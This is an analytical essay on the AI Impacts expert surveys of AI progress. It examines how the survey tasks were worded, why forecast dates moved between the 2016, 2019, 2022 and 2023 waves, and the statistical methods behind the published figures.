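For the task labelled "Simple Python code given spec and examples", an AI system must write concise, efficient and readable Python code that implements quicksort. Quicksort is a standard way to sort a list: it picks one item, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then does the same to each part. Unlike a chatbot asked for a quicksort program, the system isn't told which method to use. It receives only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, and it must work out the method from the examples. A program that called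 Python's built-in sorting function would produce a sorted list, but it would not implement the method in the examples.

One can also make the task sound too hard. The description doesn't clearly exclude a system that saw thousands of quicksort programs during training and recognizes the pattern. "Given only" might refer to the materials for this one problem, which would make the task close to ordinary programming, or to everything the system has ever learned from, which would require it to rediscover an algorithm. Either way, the algorithms are simple, so a system could succeed without being able to build a large piece of software.

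#### A song good enough for the Top 40

The song must be "good enough to reach" the US Top 40, but it doesn't have to reach it. Chart positions also depend on promotion and the performer's fame, so a song could meet the standard and never chart. A song could also fall short of the standard and chart because people were curious about AI music. This makes the task hard to judge, since the most obvious evidence, a chart position, is unreliable.

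The second sentence of the description adds a requirement that the label omits, which is that the system must produce the complete song as an audio file. It therefore has to supply the performance and the recording as well as good lyrics and a melody. The description doesn't say how often the system must succeed, so it is unclear whether generating a thousand songs and picking the best would count.

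Imitating a particular artist was a separate task from writing a Top 40 song, and some respondents thought it much easier. In the 2016 results on AI Impacts' page, the fixed-years framing gave a median 60% chance of a convincing imitation within ten years, compared with 27.5% for the song. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answers for the two tasks were identical. Only about 20 people answered for each task in each framing, so the gap could partly be chance, but the 2023 survey also gave the imitation an earlier date than the song.

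The bestseller task has a similar "good enough" standard, and it allows a short story as well as a novel. The label "NYT best-selling fiction" is accurate, but calling it the "novel" task wrongly implies that the AI must write a whole book.

#### Go with no more games than a human

The Go task, given a date of 2034, limits the AI to as many training games as the best human players have played. AlphaGo, a system from Google DeepMind, had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the first survey began. But according to an estimate in the survey's note, AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played 50,000 in his life. To meet the standard, a system would have to reach at least the same level with about one two-thousandth as many games.

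This task mainly tests how efficiently AI learns, and the result depends on what counts as a game. According to the note, AlphaGo's games against itself count, so a lab couldn't avoid the limit by having the system practice alone. But a human player also studies positions and imagines many continuations without finishing a game, and it's unclear from the description how much of this an AI may do. It's also unclear whether the AI may first learn from other games, which is explicitly allowed in the task on random computer games.

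Labs also have little commercial reason to train a Go system on so few games, so the lack of one would be weak evidence that they can't.

#### Theorems that the system also chooses

The task labeled "Publishable math theorems" requires an AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals, and to come up with the theorems itself. The label mentions only publishability. Proving one famous conjecture would not be enough, because mathematicians had chosen the statement and one success isn't routine. The AI would have to regularly find and prove its own results, which could be less famous as long as they were good enough for those journals.

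Choosing a theorem is a different skill from proving one. Many true statements are easy to generate but too trivial or obscure to publish, so the system needs some sense of what mathematicians find interesting. The Putnam competition doesn't test this, because the organizers supply the problems and know that solutions exist. This difference may help explain why the 2016 survey's forecast for the theorems task was almost ten years later than its forecast for the Putnam. Respondents who were asked for the probability within a fixed number of years were particularly doubtful, giving a median 40% chance within 50 years.

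The 2018 paper's label for this task, "Math Research", could also mislead readers because the same chart includes the occupation "AI researcher". On its results page, AI Impacts warns against concluding that respondents considered AI research harder than mathematics. The "Math Research" date is for a single task, while the "AI researcher" date is for a whole job. A question about the job of mathematician should have produced a later date than the theorem task did.

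### How the wording changed

AI Impacts said in 2022 that it had changed a small number of questions since 2016. The descriptions of the 32 tasks in its 2022 questionnaire differ substantively from the 2016 versions in two places. The Atari item has the added word "initially", as mentioned earlier. In the list-sorting item, the 2016 wording was that Neural Turing Machines, a kind of neural network with a separate memory, "have not been able to do this", and the 2022 wording was that "the original Neural Turing Machines could not do this".

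Both edits are in background notes. They could have made the tasks sound slightly closer to solved, but they probably didn't move either date by much, and they can't explain changes across the other 30 tasks. The team used the same 32 descriptions again in 2023.

Other background notes stayed the same. In 2023, the item on recognizing an object from one picture still said that "currently" deep networks often need hundreds of examples, and cited papers from 2015 and 2016. The LEGO item still described a 2016 robot that could join single large pieces. These notes may have reminded some respondents of an older state of the field, although active researchers probably relied more on their own knowledge.

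Some standards also changed between surveys, even though the wording stayed the same. The theorems must be publishable in top journals "today", which meant 2016 in the first survey and 2023 in the third. The best StarCraft players and the songs in the Top 40 change over time. The history essay must get past plagiarism detectors, which a respondent in 2023 might have taken to include software that detects AI-written text. For most tasks, these shifts are probably small compared with the changes in AI over the same seven years. The essay may be an exception, because such software could make the task harder even as AI writing improves.

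## Why were most dates later in 2022 than in 2016?

In their 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and report that 3 dates moved earlier and 15 moved later. The later dates are surprising because AI improved a great deal over those years, but they don't necessarily mean that researchers had become more pessimistic. Some of the 2016 dates had passed by 2022, and respondents can't give a date in the past. AI had already done some of the tasks, although many respondents seem not to have thought so. Small samples and slow progress in robotics probably explain some of the rest.

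### Counting all 32 tasks

The 18 tasks are probably the ones on the main chart of the 2018 paper. Grace and colleagues don't say whether they used the 2022 dates or the 2023 ones for their count, but the Go task suggests they used the 2022 dates. Its date was 2034 in the 2016 survey and 2033 at the latest in the 2023 survey, so a comparison with 2023 should have found at least four earlier dates, not three.

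The three that moved earlier were almost certainly the Putnam competition, the bestseller and the publishable theorems. The first two fell from about 2050 to before 2040. The date for the theorems was 2059 in the 2016 survey and 2045 in the 2023 survey. A chart that sorts forecasts by how far they fell between 2022 and 2023 places the theorems below HLMI, which fell by 13 years. The date for the theorems therefore fell by at most 13 years, which means it was 2058 at the latest in the 2022 survey.

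An exact recount over all 32 tasks would need the raw answers, but the published figures settle the direction for most of them.

| Direction, 2016 to 2022 | Tasks | Evidence | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Putnam competition, bestseller, publishable theorems | Limits on the 2022 dates | 3 |
| Later | Angry Birds, World Series of Poker, laundry, StarCraft II | The 2016 date came before the 2022 survey | 4 |
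| Almost certainly later | Sorting lists, half of Atari games, short factual questions, grouping unseen objects | The 2016 date fell within 16 months after the 2022 survey | 4 |
| Later | Equations of a virtual world | 2031 in 2016, after 2035 in 2022 | 1 |
| Probably later | 11 of these 12: translating text, telephone banking, transcribing speech, reading aloud, Python code, history essay, Top 40 song, explaining moves, all Atari games, Go, LEGO, five-kilometer race | The paper's count of 15 | 11 |
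| Unknown | The twelfth task from the row above, and eight tasks that the 2018 chart left out | None | 9 |

The twelfth task is unnamed in the table because the appendix to the 2018 paper marks 19 tasks as charted, but the chart has only 18. Even if all nine unknown dates moved earlier, 20 dates would have moved later and 12 earlier. In 2016, the three tasks whose dates are known to have moved earlier were all expected to take more than 30 years, while no other task was expected to take more than 18.

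### Dates that had already arrived

The midpoints of the 2016 and 2022 surveys are about 6.1 years apart. The 2016 forecasts for Angry Birds, poker, laundry and StarCraft II were all shorter than that, so their dates had passed by the time of the 2022 survey. The earliest possible answer in 2022 was zero years, so the new dates for these tasks had to be later, even if every respondent thought that AI could already do them.

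A weaker version of this effect applies to tasks that were due soon after 2022. Suppose a forecaster learns nothing between the surveys except that AI still can't do the task. The forecaster should then rule out the years that have passed and spread the probability over the years that remain. If $F$ is the original curve and $s$ is the time that has passed, the new median is the time $t$ at which

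$$1 - F(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - F(s)\right)$$

The earlier example gamma curve for laundry, with $k = 3$ and $\theta = 2$, has its median 5.3 years after the first survey, in late 2021. It leaves a 41% chance that the task is still not feasible after 6.1 years. If that happens, the new median is 8.5 years after the first survey, in late 2024. The date has moved three years later, although the forecaster's view of the task's difficulty has not changed. With an exponential curve, the date moves one year later for every year that passes.

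The number of years respondents expected to wait is therefore a better guide to their optimism than the date. For the Top 40 song, the median wait in the fixed-probabilities framing was 10 years in 2016 and, from a rough reading of the answers, about 5 years in 2022. The date moved from 2026 to about 2027 even though the expected wait had roughly halved.

### Fitting a curve to a finished task

Respondents who think AI can already do a task should answer zero years for all three probabilities, and some did. *Forecasting AI Progress* reproduces answers from 2016 in which at least one person gave zero years even for a 90% chance of AI winning the World Series of Poker, and at least one did the same for recognizing an object seen once.

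Because a gamma curve starts at 0%, it misses these three points by 10, 50 and 90 percentage points, whatever its shape and scale. The sum of squares is always

$$0.1^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.07$$

Since no curve fits better than any other, the result depends on how the software handles this case. The data-cleaning rules in the two papers don't mention zeros in answers about timing.

In the fixed-years framing, someone who believes AI can already do the task would answer 100% for 10, 20 and 50 years. Many curves fit these answers almost perfectly. One has a median of a month, while another, with $k = 50$ and $\theta = 0.1$, has a median of about 5 years. Someone sure that AI would manage the task in 2027 would also give these answers. For this half of the sample, the method can't distinguish people who think AI can already do the task from people who think it will within ten years.

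Even if the software handled these answers perfectly, the published date would usually lie some way after the survey. Suppose a share $q$ of respondents think the task is done, and the others have exponential curves with a median of $m$ years. The averaged curve reaches 50% after

$$T = m \log_2\left(2(1 - q)\right)$$

With $m = 5$, the horizon is 5 years if no respondents think the task is already done, 3.4 years if 20% do, and 1.3 years if 40% do. It reaches zero only when half do. A short horizon can therefore reflect disagreement about what AI can do now as well as expectations about the future.

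### Tasks that AI had already done

Levermore (2023) judged in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. Levermore counted only achievements that developers had made public, so the number of feasible tasks was probably higher.

February 2023 was six to eight months after the 2022 survey. The definition of "feasible" allows a lab up to a year, so anything AI had done by February 2023 was already feasible when the 2022 respondents answered. If Levermore's count is right, the correct answer for about ten tasks was zero years.

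Levermore estimated that the 2016 respondents had expected AI to meet about nine tasks by then, one fewer than it did. The estimate uses only the fixed-probabilities answers, but it makes general disappointment with AI progress an unlikely reason for the later dates.

*Forecasting AI Progress* used a stricter count and got a lower number: by January 2022, AI had achieved two of the 2016 tasks that its team checked. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon, beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker in July 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020. The team calculated from the 2016 answers that AI should have achieved about four of the tasks by then, with a 95% range of one to seven, so two was within the expected range. The team said several language tasks might already be feasible, but it knew of nobody who had tested recent models on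 them.

Poker shows that a later date can be misleading. The 2016 date was about January 2020, and Pluribus won roughly six months before that. The forecast was very accurate, but poker counts as a task that "moved later" because the 2022 respondents still gave dates for it.

Critics of the 2022 survey have complained that its respondents said AI was years away from doing several tasks it had already done. They take this as a sign that the respondents didn't know their own field and that the good 2016 forecasts were luck.

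The dates were later partly because the task descriptions are strict. Pluribus beat professionals at poker, but it didn't enter the World Series, a tournament with a large field. Agent57 beat a benchmark of human scores, while the survey item requires an AI to outperform professional testers on "all Atari games". DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of players on the European StarCraft II server, but the item is about the very best. People who checked the list after the survey also disagreed about translation, transcription and the history essay, so a respondent who answered 2025 for one of these may have been applying a high standard.

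Many respondents may also have been judging work outside their specialty, because the survey assigned tasks at random. A researcher in computer vision, for example, might not have heard of Pluribus. The wording could have added to the problem, since asking "how many years until" a task is feasible suggests that it isn't yet, and neither framing offered "already feasible" as an option.

These replies make the 2022 answers easier to understand, but don't fully justify them as forecasts. If respondents didn't know what AI could do in 2022, they based their dates for the next few years on a mistaken view of the present. That matters less for the longer forecasts, because being wrong about the present by a year or two makes little difference for a task expected in 2035. Such ignorance also wouldn't show that the 2016 forecasts were luck, since knowing the latest results and judging the pace of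 progress are different skills.

### How much could be chance?

Each 2016 task forecast rests on only a few dozen answers, which varied widely. For the bestseller, 15 people gave the number of years until a 50% chance, and the middle half of their answers ran from 12.5 to 50 years. For laundry, 14 people gave answers from 1 year to 100. Another sample of the same size could easily have put the bestseller's date several years earlier or later.

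Chance, however, should move about as many dates earlier as later. If each of the 18 dates had been equally likely to move either way, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would have been less than 1%. But four of the 15 had to move later because they had already passed. Without those four, the split is 11 to 3, and the probability of a split at least that uneven is about 6%. Even that overstates the evidence, because each respondent answered about four tasks and the results for different tasks are not fully independent. The tendency toward later dates is probably real but weaker than the 15 to 3 split suggests.

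Chance could also have affected which dates moved earlier and which moved later. A task may have had one of the earliest or latest dates in 2016 partly because of who happened to answer. A new sample would tend to bring such dates back toward the middle, and the earliest dates did move later and the latest ones earlier. The Putnam competition's date moved at least ten years earlier, and it had 45 answers in 2016, so chance is unlikely to explain all of that change.

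### What researchers said in 2019

The 2019 survey by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues took place about halfway between the two ESPAI waves. The team invited all 2,652 authors from the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences, of whom 524 responded and 296 gave usable forecasts. The team also wrote again to all 352 of the 2016 respondents. Eighty-four replied, and the team could compare the task forecasts of 41 of them with the answers they gave in 2016.

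Each respondent gave forecasts for three tasks. New respondents received tasks from a set of 18 used in 2016 and four additional ones, while returning respondents received tasks they had answered in 2016. Asking about public achievement instead of feasibility should have produced later dates. Some tasks also became harder. The bestseller had to be a novel that reached the list, and the high-school essay became a ten-page college essay. The LEGO task became easier because the robot could now use specialized hardware.

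*Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the new respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of the 18 tasks. The date for the Putnam competition moved 29 years earlier, the bestseller 25 years and the theorems 12 years. The team suggests that advances in language models may explain the change for the bestseller. These shifts don't match the dates that Grace and colleagues published because the team used a different way of averaging for both surveys.

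At first sight, this contradicts the 2022 result. But the two framings disagree, as the median raw answers for eight of the tasks show:

| Task | Years to a 50% chance, 2016 | Years to a 50% chance, 2019 | Chance within 10 years, 2016 | Chance within 10 years, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 10 | 55% | 80% |
| Telephone banking | 6 | 8 | 40% | 90% |
| Assemble LEGO | 10 | 9 | 58% | 60% |
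| Simple Python code | 10 | 10 | 50% | 70% |
| Read text aloud | 10 | 3 | 50% | 95% |
| Top 40 song | 10 | 5.5 | 27.5% | 60% |
| Best-selling novel | 30 | 15 | 1% | 20% |
| Putnam competition | 35 | 12.5 | 5% | 50% |

The median chance of success within ten years rose for all 18 tasks. One group gave a later date for telephone banking, while the other more than doubled its chance. A likely reason is that ten years was the shortest period in the 2016 question and the longest in the 2019 one, and people may give low numbers for the first period and high numbers for the last. The team argues that an earlier date in 2019 must reflect a real change in beliefs because the 2019 question set a stricter standard, but this doesn't account for the change in periods.

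The fixed-probabilities framing used the same three probabilities in both years, so it gives a fairer comparison. Its median horizon became shorter for 11 tasks, longer for six and stayed the same for Python. But 3.35 years had passed between the surveys, and once that time is added, seven dates moved earlier and 11 later. The seven include the bestseller, the Putnam competition and the theorems, the same three that moved earlier by 2022. Each median comes from only 10 to 26 people, so the result for any single task is weak evidence. Still, the overall pattern looks more like the 2022 result than the count of 13 out of 18 does.

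The returning respondents are useful because a change in who answered can't explain a change in their forecasts. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they gave longer timelines in 2019 than in 2016 ($p = 0.04$), although the team found no significant difference when it compared the fitted curves. Their median horizons became shorter for nine tasks and longer for seven, so the longer timelines probably reflect later calendar dates. On the whole, these researchers seem to have expected about as long a wait after three years as they had before.

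Individual forecasts were much less stable. In 2016, one person expected AI to take 200 years to handle the Putnam competition, and in 2019 the same person expected it to take 5. Two people had expected AI to work out the equations of a virtual world within 1 or 2 years, and three years later their median answer was 16.5 years.

### Where progress was slower than expected

Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than the 2016 forecasts in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The robotics tasks are the best evidence that some researchers had lowered their expectations. The median expected wait for the LEGO task fell by only one year between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, although more than three years had passed and the new description allowed specialized hardware. The date for the five-kilometer race probably moved later too, even though the date forecast in 2016,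 2028, was still six years away in 2022.

Laundry is less clear. Its date had to move later by 2022, but in 2019 the group that gave a number of years nearly doubled its estimate, while the group that gave probabilities became more confident that AI would do the task within a given time.

Researchers also seem to have seen little progress toward AI that can derive the equations of a virtual world. In 2016 they expected it to take 14.8 years, and in 2022 they still expected it to take about 13 years or more, so in those six years the expected wait fell by two years at most.

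Slow progress in games may partly reflect a lack of effort. AI hadn't beaten the best human players at Angry Birds by 2022, though the 2016 respondents had expected this sooner than any other task. Academic teams with limited computing power had won the annual competition in most years, and *Forecasting AI Progress* suggests that the task may have been feasible but untried by any large lab. But the competition's organizers thought deep learning was poorly suited to the game. The 2016 forecast was too optimistic if they were right, but it could have been correct under the survey's definition of feasible if the task only lacked a well-funded attempt.

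## Which dates moved between 2022 and 2023, and what explains the change?

Grace and colleagues report that 21 of the 32 dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 and 11 moved later, with an average change of 1.0 year earlier. The samples are too small to establish the change for any single task. Overall, though, researchers expected a shorter wait than they had 15 months before, especially for tasks that involve language. Progress in language models is the most likely reason, although the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

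### The average change

Seven of the 11 tasks that moved later are games or robotics tasks: StarCraft II, Angry Birds, poker, the two Atari tasks, LEGO and laundry. The other four are sorting lists, grouping unseen objects, the history essay and either the new-angle video or the publishable theorems.

The expected date for writing a bestseller moved earlier by more than the date for any other task. According to AI Impacts, the expected wait fell by more than half, and the new date was about 2030. That is a wait of about seven years from 2023, so the wait in 2022 must have been more than 14 years, and the date moved by at least about six years. The average change for the other 31 tasks would be about 0.8 years at most. The next largest changes were for translating a newly discovered language, doing well in the Putnam competition, writing simple Python code and answering questions without definite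 answers.

The changes varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. Grace and colleagues also give a standard error of 0.18 for the average, which doesn't fit that standard deviation. The standard error of an average of 32 independent values is

$$\frac{\text{SD}}{\sqrt{32}} = \frac{2.0}{5.66} \approx 0.35$$

Dividing the average itself, 1.0, by the square root of 32 gives 0.18, so the published figure may be a mistake. With the larger standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the average change is about 0.3 to 1.7 years earlier, instead of 0.6 to 1.4. Neither interval includes zero, but both are probably too narrow, because each person answered about four questions and the same news could have affected many tasks at once.

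### Why an unchanged wait gives a later date

If the 2023 respondents had expected the same waits as the 2022 respondents, every date would have moved about a year later. The midpoints of the two surveys were about 15 months apart, but the published dates seem to count from the calendar year of the survey, which makes the difference one year. The average date instead moved a year earlier, so the average wait must have shrunk by about two years.

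Part of that reduction is normal. As the laundry example showed, when time passes without news, a predicted date tends to move later, but usually by less than the time that has passed. Instead, the dates moved a year earlier on average, which suggests either that researchers had learned something that made the tasks look easier or that different researchers had answered.

A task's date can move later even when researchers expect a shorter wait, because the 2023 wait is counted from a year later. Suppose that researchers cut all their expected waits by a quarter between the surveys. A task that was 12 years away in 2022 would be 9 years away in 2023, and its date would move from 2034 to 2032. A task that was 3 years away would be 2.25 years away, and its date would move slightly later, from 2025 to 2025.25. Tasks that researchers already expected soon had little room to move earlier.

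### Tests of each task

Grace and colleagues tested whether the answers for each task differed between the two surveys, using only the fixed-probabilities group. These respondents had stated the number of years until a 50% chance, so the team could compare their answers directly. The fixed-years answers are harder to compare because, as Adamczewski points out, the questions refer to different calendar years in each survey. "Within 10 years" meant by 2032 in the 2022 survey and by 2033 in the 2023 survey.

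The team used Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means. A trimmed mean is an average that leaves out a fixed share of the lowest and highest answers, often 20% at each end. This suits the survey data because a few respondents answered "never" or gave enormous numbers, which would dominate an ordinary average. The test divides the difference between the two trimmed means by its standard error. The team used a bootstrap version, which estimates how unusual the result is by resampling the data.

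The table of results doesn't show whether the differences are in waits or in calendar dates, but they are almost certainly in waits, since respondents were asked for waits. The numbers also fit this reading. The difference is positive for 27 of the 32 tasks, which is too many for a difference in dates, because only 21 dates moved earlier. A date moves earlier only if the wait shortens by more than the 1.25 years between the surveys, and the difference exceeds 1.25 years for 19 tasks, which is close to 21.

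Seven tasks had a p-value below 0.05, and the wait became shorter for all of them:

| Task | Reduction in the wait (years) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-selling novel or story | 6.06 | 2.42 to 9.70 | 0.0038 |
| Translate speech learned from subtitles | 2.70 | 0.77 to 4.63 | 0.0072 |
| Transcribe speech | 2.74 | 1.06 to 4.41 | 0.0116 |
| Questions without definite answers | 5.00 | 1.11 to 8.90 | 0.0258 |
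| Five-kilometer race | 3.54 | 0.29 to 6.80 | 0.0362 |
| Video from a new angle | 1.90 | 0.15 to 3.65 | 0.0366 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2.25 | 0.19 to 4.32 | 0.0398 |

A p-value below 0.05 is weaker evidence here than it would be for a single test, because 32 tests would produce one or two such results on average even if no wait had changed. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0016, and none of the seven tasks has a p-value below that. A less strict method limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. None of the tasks passes with a limit of 10%, but all seven pass with a limit of 20%.

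These results don't show that researchers changed their minds about any particular task, such as transcription or the robot race. The evidence is strongest for the bestseller, but its change is the largest of 32 noisy ones, so chance probably exaggerated it. For example, the 2022 respondents who happened to get that question may have been unusually skeptical.

The tests also check only whether the wait became shorter at all, whereas a date moves earlier only if the wait shrinks by more than the 1.25 years between the surveys. The bestseller is the only task whose whole confidence interval lies above 1.25 years. Transcription comes close, with a lower limit of 1.06.

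The other 25 results don't rule out a change. Each test compares roughly 50 answers from 2022 with roughly 125 from 2023, and the typical standard error is about 1.6 years. A test therefore has a good chance of detecting a real change only if the change is around three years or more. For LEGO, the interval runs from a wait 1.7 years shorter to one 2.6 years longer, so the test provides little evidence about whether researchers became more or less optimistic.

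### The overall pattern

The combined evidence is much stronger. If each wait had been equally likely to become longer or shorter, independently of the others, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 5 would occur about once in 9,000 trials. Seven or more false positives in 32 independent tests would occur about once in 1,000. The tasks aren't fully independent, so the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still a poor explanation for so many changes in the same direction.

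It's fairly clear that the expected wait became shorter, but less clear that it fell by much more than the 1.25 years between the surveys. The average reduction across the 32 tests is 1.6 years, and the standard errors imply a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 2.2. Subtracting the 1.25 years leaves an average date about 0.4 years earlier, with an interval that includes no change. The published average of 1.0 year also includes the fixed-years group, and it comes from the averaged curves instead of trimmed means.

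The two measures also moved in opposite directions on some tasks. In the fixed-probabilities group, the wait for deriving the equations of a virtual world became 3.5 years longer ($p = 0.058$), but the published date moved earlier. The same group's wait for beating novices at half of the Atari games fell by 1.6 years, while the published date moved later. The fixed-years group's answers may have moved the other way on these tasks, or the different ways of averaging may explain the mismatch. Either way, the significance test for a task does not test the change in its published date.

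### Progress in language models

The 2023 survey didn't ask respondents why their forecasts had changed, and most had probably not taken part in 2022. *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi's commentary on the 2023 results, suggested that the next survey ask what had changed people's minds over the past year. Without such a question, the causes have to be inferred from which forecasts moved and who gave them.

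The most obvious possible explanation is the progress of language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, both between the two surveys. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues also list Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing AI Chat and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude among the events of an "eventful year". If these systems changed researchers' expectations, the forecasts for language tasks should have changed most.

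The table below groups the 32 tasks by subject, with the history essay and the bestseller under language. The waits come from the fixed-probabilities group only, while the dates in the last column come from the full sample.

| Subject | Tasks | Average reduction in the wait (years) | Tasks with a shorter wait | Tasks with an earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and speech | 11 | 2.7 | 11 | 10 |
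| Music | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Code and mathematics | 4 | 1.6 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Robotics | 3 | 1.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Images and video | 3 | 1.1 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Games | 7 | 0.8 | 5 | 2 |
| Explaining moves, equations of a virtual world | 2 | −0.9 | 1 | 2 |

The average wait fell by 2.7 years for the 11 language tasks and by 1.0 year for the 10 games and robotics tasks. The difference is about 1.7 years, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.9 if the tasks are treated as independent. Without the two largest changes, which were for the bestseller and the questions that have no definite answer, the average fall for the language tasks is 2.1 years, still larger than for the games and robotics tasks.

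Short waits have little room to shrink, which may well explain the results for Angry Birds and poker, two of the five soonest tasks in 2023. It doesn't explain why StarCraft II, the full set of Atari games, laundry and LEGO moved later, since they ranked between 13th and 27th. Reading text aloud and transcribing speech both moved earlier, even though they ranked 6th and 7th.

The pattern also matches AI's recent progress, which Levermore found was faster in text and coding than in games and robotics. A researcher who followed the field would have had good reason to shorten their expected wait for language tasks more than for other tasks.

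Some results fit less well. ChatGPT could write school essays, so the history essay should have been one of the clearest cases, but its date moved later. The wait for it fell by 1.2 years, roughly the time between the surveys. It had the second-earliest date of any task in 2023, so there was little room for an earlier one. As discussed earlier, curves that start at zero and software that detects AI writing may also have kept the date late.

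The change for the five-kilometer race is harder to explain. The expected wait fell by 3.5 years, more than for most language tasks, although a better language model doesn't obviously help a robot run. The drop could be due to chance, as one or two of the seven low p-values probably are. Some researchers may also have taken progress in language as a sign that AI in general was advancing faster than they had thought.

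Another question gives this broader explanation only weak support. Respondents said whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. The share who chose the second half rose from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023, but it had been 67% in 2016. The question also covers respondents' whole time in their area, a median of five years, so one unusual year would be slow to affect the answers.

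### Different respondents

The 2023 survey added four publication venues, so its forecasts could have moved simply because it reached different people. Grace and colleagues wrote in the preprint that NeurIPS and ICML authors had very similar opinions to the full sample "where we checked". In the final paper, they compared the two groups on every task and found only small gaps for all but two of the older tasks.

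The effect on the published dates should be smaller still. About 42% of the 2023 participants had not published at NeurIPS or ICML, so if their date for a task differed from the others' by half a year, the combined date would move by about 0.2 years. The differences also go in both directions, and they average only about 0.1 years over the 32 tasks. That would change the average date by a few weeks at most, so the new venues can't account for an average move of a year.

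For the full set of Atari games, the gap was 4.5 years, so by the same rough calculation the new venues could have moved the date by almost two years. The table doesn't show clearly which group gave the later date, so the change of venues might explain why the Atari date moved later, or the date might have moved even later without it. For telephone banking, the gap of 1.3 years would shift the date by about half a year.

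The other gaps between the venue groups are surprisingly small. Each task had about 250 answers, and two groups drawn from so few people should often differ by a year or more on distant tasks, even if they hold the same views. For publishable theorems, which respondents expected to take 22 years, the published gap is less than a month. In the comparison between 2022 and 2023, the confidence interval for the same task was more than 14 years wide. Grace and colleagues don't explain why the groups agree so closely. The comparison is reassuring but would be worth repeating with the public data.

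Each survey also invited authors from a different year, so even the NeurIPS and ICML authors weren't the same group. Surveying the same people each time would solve this problem. AI Impacts did contact earlier respondents again in 2022 to compare their answers with those from 2016 and 2019, but the published results include no such comparison between 2022 and 2023.

### Payment and changes to the survey

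The $50 payment was probably new in 2023, since AI Impacts doesn't mention one in its account of the 2022 survey. Money could attract people with less interest in the future of AI, and it could affect how carefully respondents answer. Neither effect would obviously make forecasts earlier. If people who find the topic exciting expect faster progress, attracting less interested people should make the dates later.

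The pilot study could in principle show how payment affects forecasts, but Grace and colleagues report only its effect on the response rate. The pilot was also too small for us to learn much about individual tasks. At the survey's overall response rate, each pilot group would have had about 150 respondents, giving about 15 answers per task.

AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, and added seven tasks to the list. If each task was equally likely to appear, nearly half of the answers about an older task came from people who also saw at least one new task. Some of the new tasks are very hard, such as solving a famous open problem in mathematics, and might have made folding laundry or writing a song seem closer by comparison. Others, such as fine-tuning a language model, might have reminded people of recent progress. The surveys weren't designed to measure such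 effects. A general effect of this kind should also have shortened the waits for games and robotics tasks, but those fell much less.

Data cleaning probably explains very little. The team treated "never" differently in the two surveys, but this hardly affects an averaged curve. Cleaning also removed a larger share of answers in 2023, but as explained above, removing falling probabilities would tend to make the dates later, not earlier. The results for the fixed-probabilities group avoid most of these problems, since its members didn't have to divide probabilities between periods and the trimmed means leave out the most extreme answers.

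### Publicity about AI

AI received far more public attention in 2023 than in 2022. Two widely signed open letters warned about its dangers, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union began to consider how to regulate it. This attention could have made researchers expect faster progress even without new technical evidence. It could also have changed who chose to answer the survey, although the vague invitation should have limited that effect.

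Many answers stayed the same between the two surveys, although a general wave of excitement should have changed most of them. In both years, the median respondent thought an argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI greatly speeds up its own development, had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median probability that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI was 10% both times. The average probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%, so respondents didn't become more alarmed either.

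These questions concern what would happen after HLMI, so someone could expect it sooner without changing their answers. The difference between language tasks and games is better evidence against a general change of mood. Even so, publicity and technical progress are difficult to separate, because ChatGPT was a major source of both. A researcher in robotics or computer vision may have learned how good language models had become from the news rather than from technical papers, and would have given the same earlier dates either way.

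## What did researchers predict for the seven tasks added in 2023?

Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to be able to do three of the seven new tasks within ten years: build a payment website, fine-tune a language model and patch a security flaw. They expected the other four to be 12 to 27 years away. AI Impacts refined the new questions over several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others. The new tasks are larger than most of the older ones, and the AI must do each without further help from people.

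### Wording and dates

| Task | What the AI receives | What it must do | Years to a 50% chance | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment website | A set of specifications | Build a website from scratch that can handle payments, including the front end, the back end and secure payment integration | 5 or fewer | by 2028 |
| Fine-tuning | A one-sentence description of the task | Download an open-source language model and fine-tune it to do better on a predetermined benchmark metric | 5 or fewer | by 2028 |
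| Security flaw | A one-sentence description of the task | Find a security flaw in open-source software that has more than 100,000 users, and fix it | about 7 to 10 | about 2030 to 2033 |
| Replication | A study published at a leading machine-learning conference | Replicate the study to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, an event in which researchers try to reproduce published results | 12 | 2035 |
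| House wiring | A one-sentence description of the task, plus the information a human would get | Physically install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Machine-learning paper | A one-sentence research question | Conduct a study that helps answer the question, and write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference | 19 | 2042 |
| Mathematical problem | A list of long-standing unsolved problems | Solve one of them | 27 | 2050 |

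The four exact horizons come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues. They printed no figure for the security flaw task, but the order of tasks in their chart gives a range. The task is the last of the 33 that respondents expected within ten years, so its date is 2033 at the latest. It also comes after the bestseller, which AI Impacts put at about 2030.

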